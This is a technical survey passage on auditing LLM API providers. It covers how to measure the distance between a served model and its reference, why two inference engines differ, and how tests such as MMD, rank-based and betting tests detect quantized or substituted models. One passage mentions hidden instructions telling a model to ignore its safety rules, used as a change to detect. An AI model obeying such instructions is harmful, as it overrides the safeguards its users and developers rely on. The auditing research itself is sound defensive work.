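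To prove the lower bound, Price and colleagues embed the problem of estimating a distance on a short list in long strings. At each step, both models output a filler token with probability 1 − 1/n. With probability 1/n, they output one token from a list of K − 1, followed only by filler. The two models differ only in their distributions over the list. A whole string contains a list token with probability about 0.63, so the TV between the models' string distributions is about 0.63 times the TV between their list distributions. But a single query returns a list token with probability only 1/n. Jiao and colleagues showed that estimating a distance on a list of K outputs takes order K/(e² log K) samples, and here each sample takes about n queries.

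Price and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists. Adar's lower bound does not rule one out, because it applies to methods that accurately estimate the probability of a single string. The multilevel scheme already avoids such estimates for most of its outputs, and a faster method would have to rely on them even less.

Stronger queries can remove nearly all dependence on length. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025), in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*, let the auditor name any set of outputs and receive a sample from within it. They estimate the TV between two unknown models with order (log log N)/e² + 1/e⁷ queries, up to logarithms of 1/e, where N is the number of possible outputs. Even for the 10⁵¹⁸ completions of 100 tokens, log log N is about 10. But at e = 0.05, the 1/e⁷ term is 1.3 billion, more than the 500 million in the table. The sets can also be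 arbitrary collections of strings, and Kumar and colleagues know of no practical way to answer such queries.

### Conditioning on intervals of outputs

If the outputs have a natural order, as numbers do, an auditor might ask for a sample from a chosen interval. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses such queries in a tolerant test against a known reference. The implementation is called Lachesis.

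To estimate the probability of an output x, the test starts with an interval around x that covers every possible output. It draws a sample from the interval, shrinks the interval to reach only as far from x as that sample, and repeats until only x is left. The test adds a small random offset to each sample to make the outputs continuous, so the average number of steps before the last is −ln P(x). For an output with a probability of one in 22,000, this average is about 10. A thousand runs, or about 11,000 samples, estimate that probability to within about 10%. Counting occurrences in ordinary samples would take about 2.2 million samples to reach the same accuracy.

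The number of queries depends on how smooth the distribution is, not on how many outputs are possible, so the test also works on infinite lists without a cut-off length. The paper measures smoothness by tilt, and the expected number of queries grows in proportion to the average tilt. To find the tilt at an output x, take each other output y and divide its probability by the total probability of the outputs after y, moving towards x and including x. The tilt is the largest of these ratios. Neighbouring numbers have similar probabilities in the binomial and Poisson distributions used in the experiments, but neighbouring strings in alphabetical order often do not. If a string with probability 0.000001 is next to one with probability 0.1, the tilt at the less probable string is at least 100,000.

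Lachesis ran about 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe on binomial samplers. The TV thresholds were 0.01 and 0.5, a much wider gap than in the running example. The number of queries grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 would require nearly 600 times as many. In a second experiment, which included samplers with deliberate errors, Lachesis accepted the correct binomial samplers after about 50,000 queries but needed 7 to 10 million to reject most of the faulty ones. A test whose query count depends on the shape of the distribution can therefore take longer to reject than to accept.

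The interface must also restrict its outputs to an interval, which the experiments did by changing the samplers' code. Those samplers turn a uniform random number into an output, so limiting the range of the random number limits the range of outputs. A text interface has no such setting. To add one, the host of a language model would have to compute the total probability of all strings that come before each end of the interval. A host that can do that can also report the probability of any single string, which would let the auditor use the much more efficient estimator for exact probabilities.

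## Measured distance between two engines running the same weights

Price and colleagues used their estimators to measure how far apart two honest servers can be. They ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B with the same weights on vLLM and SGLang. Both engines computed in BF16 and sampled at temperature 1 from the top 20 tokens. Each engine generated 512 continuations of the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint". They disabled the end-of-string token so that every continuation was exactly 500 tokens long.

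The estimated distance was TV 0.586 (l1 1.17). Each sequence's score lies between 0 and 1, so with 1,024 sequences the 95% margin of error is at most about 0.03. An observer who knew both distributions could identify which engine generated a single story with about 79% accuracy. The distance is almost three times the reject threshold in the running example (TV 0.2), although the two servers run the same model at the same nominal precision with the same sampling settings.

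### Scoring a sequence the way the engine generated it

The estimator needs the probability of every sampled sequence under both engines. Each engine has an interface that scores a complete text in one call, but the calculation differs from the one used in generation. An engine generates one token at a time but can process many positions of a finished text in parallel, which *DiFR* describes as often three to five times as fast. The batching, the order of the additions and the rounding can therefore differ between scoring and generation.

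Price and colleagues tested these interfaces by having each engine score sequences it had generated. An engine cannot draw a token that has probability zero, so none of these sequences should score zero. SGLang's interface gave probability zero to 37% of its own sequences, and vLLM's did so for 0.6%. A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a single zero makes it zero, and an error on about one token in 1,100 is enough to produce SGLang's figure.

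These errors are almost the same on every call, so averaging doesn't remove them, and a stable estimate isn't evidence that the estimate is correct. With the built-in interfaces, the estimated TV was 0.550 instead of 0.586. The change is small, probably because two errors partly cancel. False zeros raise the estimate, but the interfaces lower it by understating the differences between the other probabilities.

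Price and colleagues replaced the built-in interfaces with a method they call replay scoring:

1. The engine generates sequences as usual, and the auditor stores them.
2. The engine generates again from the same prompt with the same batch size, but at every step a small program replaces the token it draws with the next token of the stored sequence.
3. Before each replacement, the program records the probabilities of the top 20 tokens and rescales them to sum to 1.

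The auditor replays every stored sequence through both engines. In these replays, neither engine gave zero probability to any of its own sequences, and the recorded log-probabilities matched those from the original sampling to within about 0.00004.

An auditor cannot install such a program on a commercial endpoint. Some endpoints return probabilities as they generate, but these may not match the distribution from which the token was sampled. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for this mismatch: further processing of the log-probabilities, and top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The returned values are also noisy, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) attributes partly to successive requests being routed to different GPUs.

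### Tokens that only one engine keeps

Sequences that contain a token in one engine's top 20 but not in the other's contribute 0.29 to the measured distance, about half of the total. Such a sequence has zero probability under the other engine, so it receives the maximum score of 1. These made up 29% of the sequences, which requires only about one such token in 1,500 if they occur at a constant rate. The other 71% averaged about 0.42.

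Price and colleagues repeated the measurement with other truncation settings, using the same setting for sampling and scoring:

| Tokens kept at each step | TV | Part from truncated sequences | Part from the rest | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by the share of sequences that both engines allow. It hardly changes between 20 and 100 tokens, so loosening the truncation rules out fewer sequences but barely changes the differences in probability. Price and colleagues do not extrapolate to a model without truncation, because the TV was still falling at 100 tokens. But truncation accounts for only 0.06 of the distance at 100 tokens, so removing it would probably leave a TV of about 0.4.

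The distance also depends on the prompt, and across six prompts it ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. The engines disagree less when the model is more certain of the next token, and the tokens it sampled had an average probability of 0.70 in the code and 0.54 in the story. On both prompts, the difference between the engines' log-probabilities for a token of probability p had a standard deviation of about 0.09(1 − p), so the two probabilities typically differ by about 0.5% of their value for a token with probability 0.95 and by about 7% for one with probability 0.2. High-probability tokens are also rarely near the truncation boundary. Price and colleagues call this explanation suggestive because they compared only the two most extreme prompts.

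### Growth with length

Price and colleagues found that the distance grows with the length of the output. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how small differences at each token can add up to a distance of this size.

On the story prompt, for tokens that both engines keep, the difference between the log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.051, so the engines typically disagree about a token's probability by about 5%. If these differences are independent, they partly cancel, and their total over n tokens has a standard deviation of s = 0.051√n. For 500 tokens s is 1.14, which means that one engine typically makes a given sequence about three times as probable as the other does. If the total also follows a bell curve, the distance is

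TV = 2Φ(s/2) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 500 tokens this gives 0.43, close to the observed average of about 0.42 among sequences that neither engine truncates. For the coding prompt, where the standard deviation is 0.040, it gives 0.35. The measured TV for that prompt was 0.37, which also includes truncated sequences.

The table applies the formula to other story lengths. The last column adds truncation, on the assumption that it affects every token at the same rate and has affected 29% of sequences by 500 tokens.

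| Tokens | TV from probability differences alone | TV with top-20 truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 250 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The formula gives too high a value for much longer outputs. For 2,000 tokens it gives 0.75 before truncation. Price and colleagues measured a total of 0.677 at that length. Truncation affected 48% of sequences, which leaves an average of about 0.38 for the rest. One likely reason is that later tokens are more predictable, as Yang and colleagues found for Llama models, so the engines disagree less about them.

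The 2,000-token run was also flawed because SGLang's batches differed between generation and replay. SGLang reserves memory for the longest output a request allows, and 512 outputs of 2,000 tokens did not fit on one GPU, so it ran smaller batches. Because of the mismatch, even replay scoring gave probability zero to 19% of SGLang's own sequences at 500 tokens and to 52% at 2,000. Price and colleagues had changed only the maximum length, but the distance at 500 tokens was 0.541 instead of 0.586, which shows how sensitive these measurements are.

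Research on reinforcement learning provides independent evidence that the difference grows with length. Developers often generate training text with one engine and compute the updates with another, so any disagreement between the two distorts training. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated answers to competition mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then scored them with the same weights in a training engine. In BF16, the gap between the two engines' log-probabilities for a whole answer widened as answers got longer. In FP16, the gap was about 24 times smaller. If FP16 reduced s by the same factor for vLLM and SGLang, the formula would give a TV of about 0.02 at 500 tokens.

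### Batch size and repeated scoring

Price and colleagues also replayed the stored sequences in batches of different sizes. The estimate was 0.363 with batches of 256 and 0.423 with batches of 1,024. The sequences still came from the original batches of 512, so these figures are not TV distances between engines running at the new batch sizes. Measuring those distances would require generating new sequences at each batch size.

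The drop from 0.586 also can't all be attributed to the batch size, because the original figure was computed from the top 20 tokens and the rescored figures from the top 100. With 100 tokens, the original batch size gave 0.45. The fairest comparison is between the two rescored figures, which use the same sequences and truncation and differ by 0.06.

Some of the measured difference between two engines may be noise that would also appear when comparing an engine with itself. Price and colleagues tested whether repeated scoring can remove this noise by comparing kernels for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens. One comparison was between PyTorch's automatic setting and the cuDNN kernel, which are identical because the automatic setting selects cuDNN. The other was between two different kernels, FlashAttention-2 and PyTorch's plain "math" kernel.

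They report that single queries could not separate the two pairs, because the differences in log-probability were about equally large in both. Averaging over repeated queries did separate them. With more repeats, the estimated TV for the identical pair kept falling, as did the estimate for an engine compared with an independent copy of itself, while the estimate for the other pair levelled off above zero. The method was right about one pair of each kind, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Auditors can still use the self-comparison as a control, by comparing the reference with itself at the same number of repeats and treating only the excess over that result as a real difference.

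The repeats were not fully independent. Price and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.08 between nearby scoring passes on vLLM, and a slow drift on SGLang. The multilevel scheme also saved less on these engines than on synthetic models, at most a factor of about 1.3 compared with the best fixed number of repeats.

### Other models and engines

The case study covers one small model, one version of each engine, one type of GPU and six prompts. Price and colleagues also switched off prefix caching (reusing earlier calculations when prompts begin the same way) and CUDA graphs (launching a recorded series of GPU operations at once), which are both common optimisations. An auditor therefore cannot use their figures to determine how far apart two engines would be when serving a large model in production. Other recent studies cover more models and engines, but they measure benchmark scores instead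 of TV.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with the Transformers library on five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They fixed the weights, prompts and hardware, used FP16, and always took the most probable token. The largest gap in scores was on a set of school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. The two systems gave different answers to 27% of the questions. If each system always gives the same answer to a given question, the average TV between their answers is 0.27 (l1 0.55), which is above the running example's reject threshold.

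Most of that gap came from hidden settings. Ollama inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words by default. Removing the token raised the model's score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. With such settings corrected, numerical differences still moved scores, but in no consistent direction. For example, turning off prefix caching in Ollama changed the same model's score on a science benchmark by 3.5 points, a net change of seven questions out of 198.

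The scores of vLLM and SGLang, the engines in the case study, never differed by more than 3.5 points on four of the five models. Two engines can therefore have nearly equal accuracy despite a large TV distance, since they can solve a problem equally often but seldom produce the same solution.

An engine's effect also depends on the model. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, found that vLLM and Transformers gave practically the same scores for small Llama and Gemma models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures, by an average of about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the difference to vLLM's kernels by elimination. But the results of Pape and colleagues show that a hidden default can have an effect at least as large, so the cause remains uncertain.

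### An accept threshold for honest providers

In the case study, an auditor with an accept threshold of TV 0.1 would reject an honest provider who had only switched from vLLM to SGLang. By the formula, with truncation included, the distance between the two engines reaches TV 0.1 after about 19 tokens and the reject threshold of 0.2 after about 65. So a threshold of TV 0.1 could be easy to meet for one-word answers but impossible for a page of text. An auditor has to state the output length, truncation and serving settings along with the threshold, and Price and colleagues recommend reporting them with any measured distance.

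Raising the accept threshold above the honest variation would make a test on long outputs nearly useless. The threshold would have to be about 0.6 to accept the change of engine at 500 tokens. A provider that kept the reference's engine could then send 60% of requests to an unrelated model and still be within the threshold, by the mixture identity.

A better option is to define the reference more narrowly, such as one engine with a stated version and batch size, if the provider can reproduce it. Auditors who accept several configurations lose some ability to detect small changes. *DiFR* sets its thresholds from a pool of configurations the auditor accepts. When the pool for one mixture-of-experts model included two types of GPU, the method still detected 4-bit quantization but was worse at detecting a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

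*DiFR* also reduces the effect of honest variation by requiring the provider and the auditor to use the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. This is consistent with the table's single-token figure of 0.02, because two distributions at TV 0.02 can agree on up to 98% of draws. The method compares each token after giving the auditor's copy of the model the provider's preceding text, so differences do not compound over the string.

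Providers can also reduce the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode in which SGLang's results no longer depend on batch size, which it identifies as the largest source of nondeterminism. Results from different engines may still differ. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), kernels whose results don't depend on batch size only slightly reduced the gap between vLLM and a training engine on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Installing matching kernels in both engines removed the gap, and every token's probability was identical to the last bit. If a provider and an auditor can both run matching kernels, the accept threshold no longer needs to allow for a change of engine.

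## Tests run on commercial endpoints and what they say about distance

Researchers have tested well over a hundred commercial endpoints since 2024, but hardly any of the tests have accept and reject thresholds in TV. Most test whether the endpoint and the reference have exactly the same distribution. Because long outputs almost never repeat, these tests compare a summary of the text, such as token frequencies or a toxicity score. A rejection is evidence that the TV is above zero, and the summary sometimes gives a lower bound on it. A pass is informative only if the test has high power (a high probability of rejecting) against every model at the reject threshold, and no test based on such a summary has that power for long outputs.

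### Token frequencies at each position

Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints with a method that needs only text. They sampled completions from each endpoint and from the reference, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar completions are within each sample and between the two samples. They measured similarity with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If the endpoint and the reference are identical, completions from different systems should agree as often as completions from the same one.

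For one prompt and completions of length L, with the kernel scaled so that every completion has similarity 1 to itself, the discrepancy is

MMD = (1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

where Pᵢ(v) and Qᵢ(v) are the probabilities that token v appears at position i. The formula ignores which tokens appear together. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes". Both words have probability one half at each position under both models, so the MMD is 0. But the models never give the same answer, so the TV is 1 (l1 2). A small MMD therefore puts no upper limit on the TV.

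The MMD does give a lower limit on the TV. The squared differences at one position add up to at most 2·TV², so the TV is at least √(MMD/2). Gao and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.03 between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights. A prompt with that value has a TV of at least 0.12 (an l1 distance of at least 0.24), but the true figure could be far higher. They also measured 0.03 between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These unrelated models would rarely write the same 50-token continuation, so their TV must be close to 1. The MMD is small partly because commercial endpoints return text, which the test compares character by character, and the frequency of a given letter at position 200 depends little on which model wrote the text.

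The null hypothesis is that the two distributions over prompt-completion pairs are equal. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew both samples from the reference to find how large an MMD would arise by chance. If that is impractical, an auditor can instead run a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the completions between the two samples and recomputes the MMD each time.

The test's median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4% at a false-rejection rate of 5%, in simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts, an average of ten completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion. Power differed greatly between models. The table gives the share of trials in which the test rejected.

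| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Same weights at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

On commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues lowered the false-rejection rate to 1% and required a difference from both the 32-bit and 16-bit references. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Three of the eleven passed on Wikipedia text and failed only on code or chat prompts, so a result applies only to the prompts the auditor chose.

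The 20 endpoints that passed may still be some distance from the reference. The test had little power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, although tests that count exact repeats could distinguish them with enough samples. An endpoint that had made a legitimate change of engine would probably pass too, even though the formula for the robot story gives a TV distance of 0.14 after 50 tokens for such a change.

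### The rank of one answer among many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but also requires a local copy of the reference. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with the local copy, then scores them and the endpoint's answer under the reference. The score is the average logarithm of the token ranks, where the reference's most probable token at each step has rank 1. A high score means that the answer contains tokens that are unlikely under the reference.

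The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the local ones. If 30 local answers score lower and 10 score the same, its position is a random number between 0.30 and 0.40. If the endpoint matches the reference, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many prompts the positions are approximately uniform between 0 and 1. The test sorts the n positions as r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₙ and measures their departure from uniformity with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

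ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The null hypothesis is again exact equality, and the test rejects when ω² is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time.

Because the position is a function of the prompt and the answer, an excess of high or low positions gives a lower bound on the TV, apart from sampling error. With 100 prompts, an auditor can subtract 0.12 for sampling error from the gap between the observed and uniform cumulative shares and report the rest as a one-sided 95% lower bound. But uniform positions do not show that the models are close. If an endpoint's answers always fall in the upper half on half of the prompts and in the lower half on the others, the TV is at least 0.5 on every prompt (an l1 distance of at least 1), but the pooled positions can still be uniform.

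Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that diverted a share of requests, varied that share from 0 to 100%, and averaged the power over all shares. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
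| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test and the MMD test each used 100 answers from the provider, sampled at temperature 0.5 and at most 30 tokens long. The rank test spread its answers over 100 prompts, and the MMD test over ten. The rank test detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and it did better than the MMD test when the provider substituted an entirely different model.

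Hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules were the easiest change to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90, about the highest this test can reach with 100 prompts. Even if every diverted answer scored above all the local ones, the test would detect a 10% share a little under half the time and a 20% share almost always, for an average of about 0.9 across shares. A provider with such distinct diverted answers is at TV 0.1 when it diverts 10% of requests, so the test would often reject a model that should be accepted in the running example.

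Price and colleagues object that the theoretical analysis of the rank test relies on assumptions about log-ranks. The analysis assumes that a token's probability falls as a power of its rank. The objection affects the predicted number of queries but not the false-rejection rate, because the positions are uniform under the null hypothesis however the ranks are distributed.

On live endpoints, the rank and MMD tests both rejected Llama 3.2 3B from two providers in more than 90% of trials. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a space that the service left out at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the MMD test's rejection rate to 21%. They count the original result as a false alarm, which is correct from a customer's point of view. But if the reference output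 always begins with a space and the endpoint's never does, the total-variation distance between the raw output distributions is 1. An auditor who doesn't care about the space has to remove it from both sets of outputs before measuring the distance.

### Small changes and part-time substitution

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of audit on the same two problems: quantized models, and providers that substitute another model on only some requests. They trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples per version, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. By the classifier bound, this gives a lower bound on the TV of about zero, which does not show that the TV is small. Benchmark scores also barely changed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, scored 82.2% on a broad knowledge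 test at full precision and 82.0% after quantization.

The MMD test detected quantization of the larger Llama models when every answer came from the quantized model. When only 20% did, the test's power fell to about 5%, the rate at which it rejects honest providers. By the mixture identity, the TV distance between that provider's output distribution and the reference is at most 0.2 (l1 0.4), so the test in the running example could accept it too. A customer who wants to detect any substitution needs a different test from one who wants to limit the distance from the reference.

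Log-probabilities were the strongest signal in this comparison, though they varied with hardware and software. Comparing texts at temperature 0 did not work, because in 100 queries no provider's output ever matched local generation exactly.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed to detect a provider that substitutes another model on only some requests. If the provider diverts a share a of requests, and each diverted answer contains a detectable signal with probability q, an auditor needs ln(1/d)/(a·q) queries to see at least one signal with probability 1 − d. At a = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 0.05, that is 60 queries. The formula works best when the genuine model almost never produces the same signal. In a control experiment, two 16-bit runs of the same model differed on up to 3% of queries. At that rate, an honest provider would produce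 about two signals in 60 queries, and a dishonest one only about three more. In the paper's experiments, whether 4-bit serving was detectable at all depended on the prompt and the model.

### A tolerance on toxicity or translation quality

The null hypothesis in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) is that two models' score distributions are within a tolerance ε of each other. The scores come from a function that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. The test needs text from both models and a way to score it, but no weights or probabilities.

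The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and sends each prompt to both models. If b and b′ are the scores of the two answers, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to give high values to scores typical of one model and low values to scores typical of the other. Its values are strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. The distance is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all networks of this kind. If the distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check after every prompt and reject as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

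Richter and colleagues tested open models, not commercial endpoints. With ε = 0, they compared Llama 3 8B with ten copies whose safety training they had removed to varying degrees. The test detected even the closest copies in almost 80% of 2,000-prompt runs, and it rejected identical models less than 5% of the time. They then set ε to 0.0038, the toxicity distance produced by changing the sampling settings. The test detected all five models they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

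The translation experiment set ε to 0.0072, the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt, and compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model. The average score for overlap with human translations was 0.17 for Llama 3 and 0.30 for Aya 23. The test detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 samples.

Because φ stays within 1/2 of zero, the distance between the score distributions is always less than their TV, which is at most the TV between the texts. A rejection is therefore evidence that the TV between the texts is above ε. At these tolerances that lower bound is small, since a TV of 0.0072 is an l1 distance of only 0.0144. With any score, a distance within ε between the score distributions puts no upper limit on the TV between the texts.

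The test also has a hidden undecided interval, a range of distances above ε where it may never reject. Suppose each answer is scored only on whether it exceeds some toxicity level, and one model's answers exceed it 55% of the time and another's 45%. The distance is then just under 0.1. Even the best φ adds only about 0.01 per prompt, on average, to the logarithm of the wealth, while dividing by e^ε subtracts ε. With ε = 0.05, the wealth shrinks and the test will probably never reject, although the distance is almost twice the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually rejects only under an added condition that rules out such cases. An auditor should therefore not treat a long run without a rejection as evidence that the distance is within ε.

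### Putting honest settings into the null hypothesis

An auditor can define the tolerance by listing the settings that an honest provider might use, instead of choosing a distance. *API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, does this with 16 to 19 configurations of the claimed model, including different temperatures, truncation rules, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint uses one of these configurations. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and text from the endpoint.

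The method scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. Like the log-perplexity method of Radvand and colleagues, it compares the answer's −ln(probability) with the value expected under the model's own next-token distributions. The score z is the difference divided by its standard deviation, so an ordinary answer from the claimed model has a z near 0.

A different temperature moves every answer's score in the same direction, so the auditor recomputes the scores at many temperatures and keeps the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. A substitute model tends to produce some answers that remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and rejects if the count exceeds the 95th percentile under honest use for every listed configuration.

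The experiments covered 26 ordinary endpoints for a Qwen and a Gemma model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-rejection rate above 6.9%. Against a provider that diverted 10% of requests to the main substitute, power ranged from 33% for short Qwen answers to 100% for long Gemma ones, except in one setting where it was zero. Even with 400 requests, the method did not detect the older Qwen release when it was served from its developer's own platform with default settings, although it usually detected the same release from another provider.

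The rank and MMD tests had no power against 10% substitution once their cutoffs allowed for the same configurations. Their test statistics respond to any change in the text, so a cutoff high enough to accept a different temperature also accepts a substitute model.

No TV threshold could reproduce the verdicts of *API-TAIL*. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 changes the probabilities to about 0.96 and 0.04. Over 400 tokens, the TV between the two settings is above 0.95 (l1 1.9), even though the provider is serving the claimed model at both. Diverting 10% of requests to another model changes the distribution by at most 0.1 in TV, yet the method is designed to reject it. A pass means that the auditor found no sign of another model, not that the outputs follow nearly the same distribution as the reference.

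### Prompts close to a tie

Some auditors only want to know whether an endpoint has changed since they last checked. They compare new outputs with old ones, so they don't need the model's weights, and they can choose the prompts most likely to reveal a change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probability. They find these prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. For most of the endpoints they tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Their null hypothesis is that the model's parameters have not changed.

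A low temperature magnifies any change when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.05. At temperature 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a TV of about 0.012. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 0.993, a TV of 0.49 (l1 0.99). Chauvin and colleagues used this effect in a text-only test that matched the accuracy of the best methods that read log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest text-only method. They tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. A rejection shows that something changed, but the distance on ordinary prompts at ordinary temperatures could be tiny.

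They motivate this kind of monitoring with a 2025 incident at Anthropic, in which infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. By the mixture identity, the overall TV distance from normal service at that peak was at most 0.16 (0.32 in l1). The test in the running example could therefore have accepted the faulty service, although Anthropic's customers would have wanted to know about the fault.

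Endpoints that return log-probabilities are easier to monitor. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return log-probabilities, and that these can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses only text. It applies repeated permutation tests to the energy distance, which, like the MMD, compares outputs within and between samples. It found that providers of nominally the same model differed greatly in stability.

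### Audits that report a size

A few audits report the size of a deviation as well as whether one exists. *Token Arena* (2026) compares an endpoint's next-token distributions with those of the developer's own service on 1,024 prompts. Its score is 100 · (1 − KL/Z), where KL is the divergence averaged over both directions and Z is a constant set on separate data. It labels an endpoint faithful at 99.5 or above, drifted between 95 and 99.5, and quantized or modified below 95. The middle label has the same purpose as an undecided interval. If Z is known, Pinsker's inequality converts the score into an upper bound on the average next-token TV, but this does not give a useful bound on the TV over long strings.

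Other audits estimate the share of substituted answers, mostly at resellers, which pass requests to another company's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. It audited three closely, and results at some of their endpoints were consistent with false claims about the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for substitution and estimates the share of answers that came from another model, using fingerprints of 16 models from 10 families. The mixture identity converts that share into a distance.

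### One-word answers

The distance is easiest to estimate when there are few possible answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter for a random number, a colour, a city, a coin flip and similar short answers. The ten tasks, each in four languages, made 40 questions, and most models answered each question 30 times at temperature 1. The answers were far from random, with a model giving its most common answer 71% of the time on the median question. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44 in total.

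The test checks the claim that an endpoint serves a particular model, using text from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of that model. For each question, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answer frequencies. It accepts the claim if the average divergence over the questions is below a cutoff, which Bruckner set by comparing models with themselves and with each other. With all 40 questions, one cutoff makes the false acceptance and false rejection rates both 7.3%. With eight questions, or about 120 queries, they rise to 10.6%.

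J has a direct link to TV. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two models answers. J is the average number of bits that one answer reveals about the coin. The two models can be described as sharing a common distribution with weight 1 − TV. Answers from the shared part reveal nothing about the coin, and the others reveal at most one bit each, so J is at most TV. For the other direction, the best guess about the coin is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty, 1 − J, to the binary entropy of that error rate. Together,

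1 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ J ≤ TV

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The table applies these bounds to Bruckner's results. They also hold for averages over questions.

| Comparison | J | TV between observed frequencies | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers (median) | 0.140 | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.87 |
| Same model from two providers (median) | 0.227 | 0.23 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 1.09 |
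| Two different models (median) | 0.463 | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.93 to 1.51 |
| Most divergent pair of providers for one model | 0.716 | 0.72 to 0.90 | 1.43 to 1.80 |

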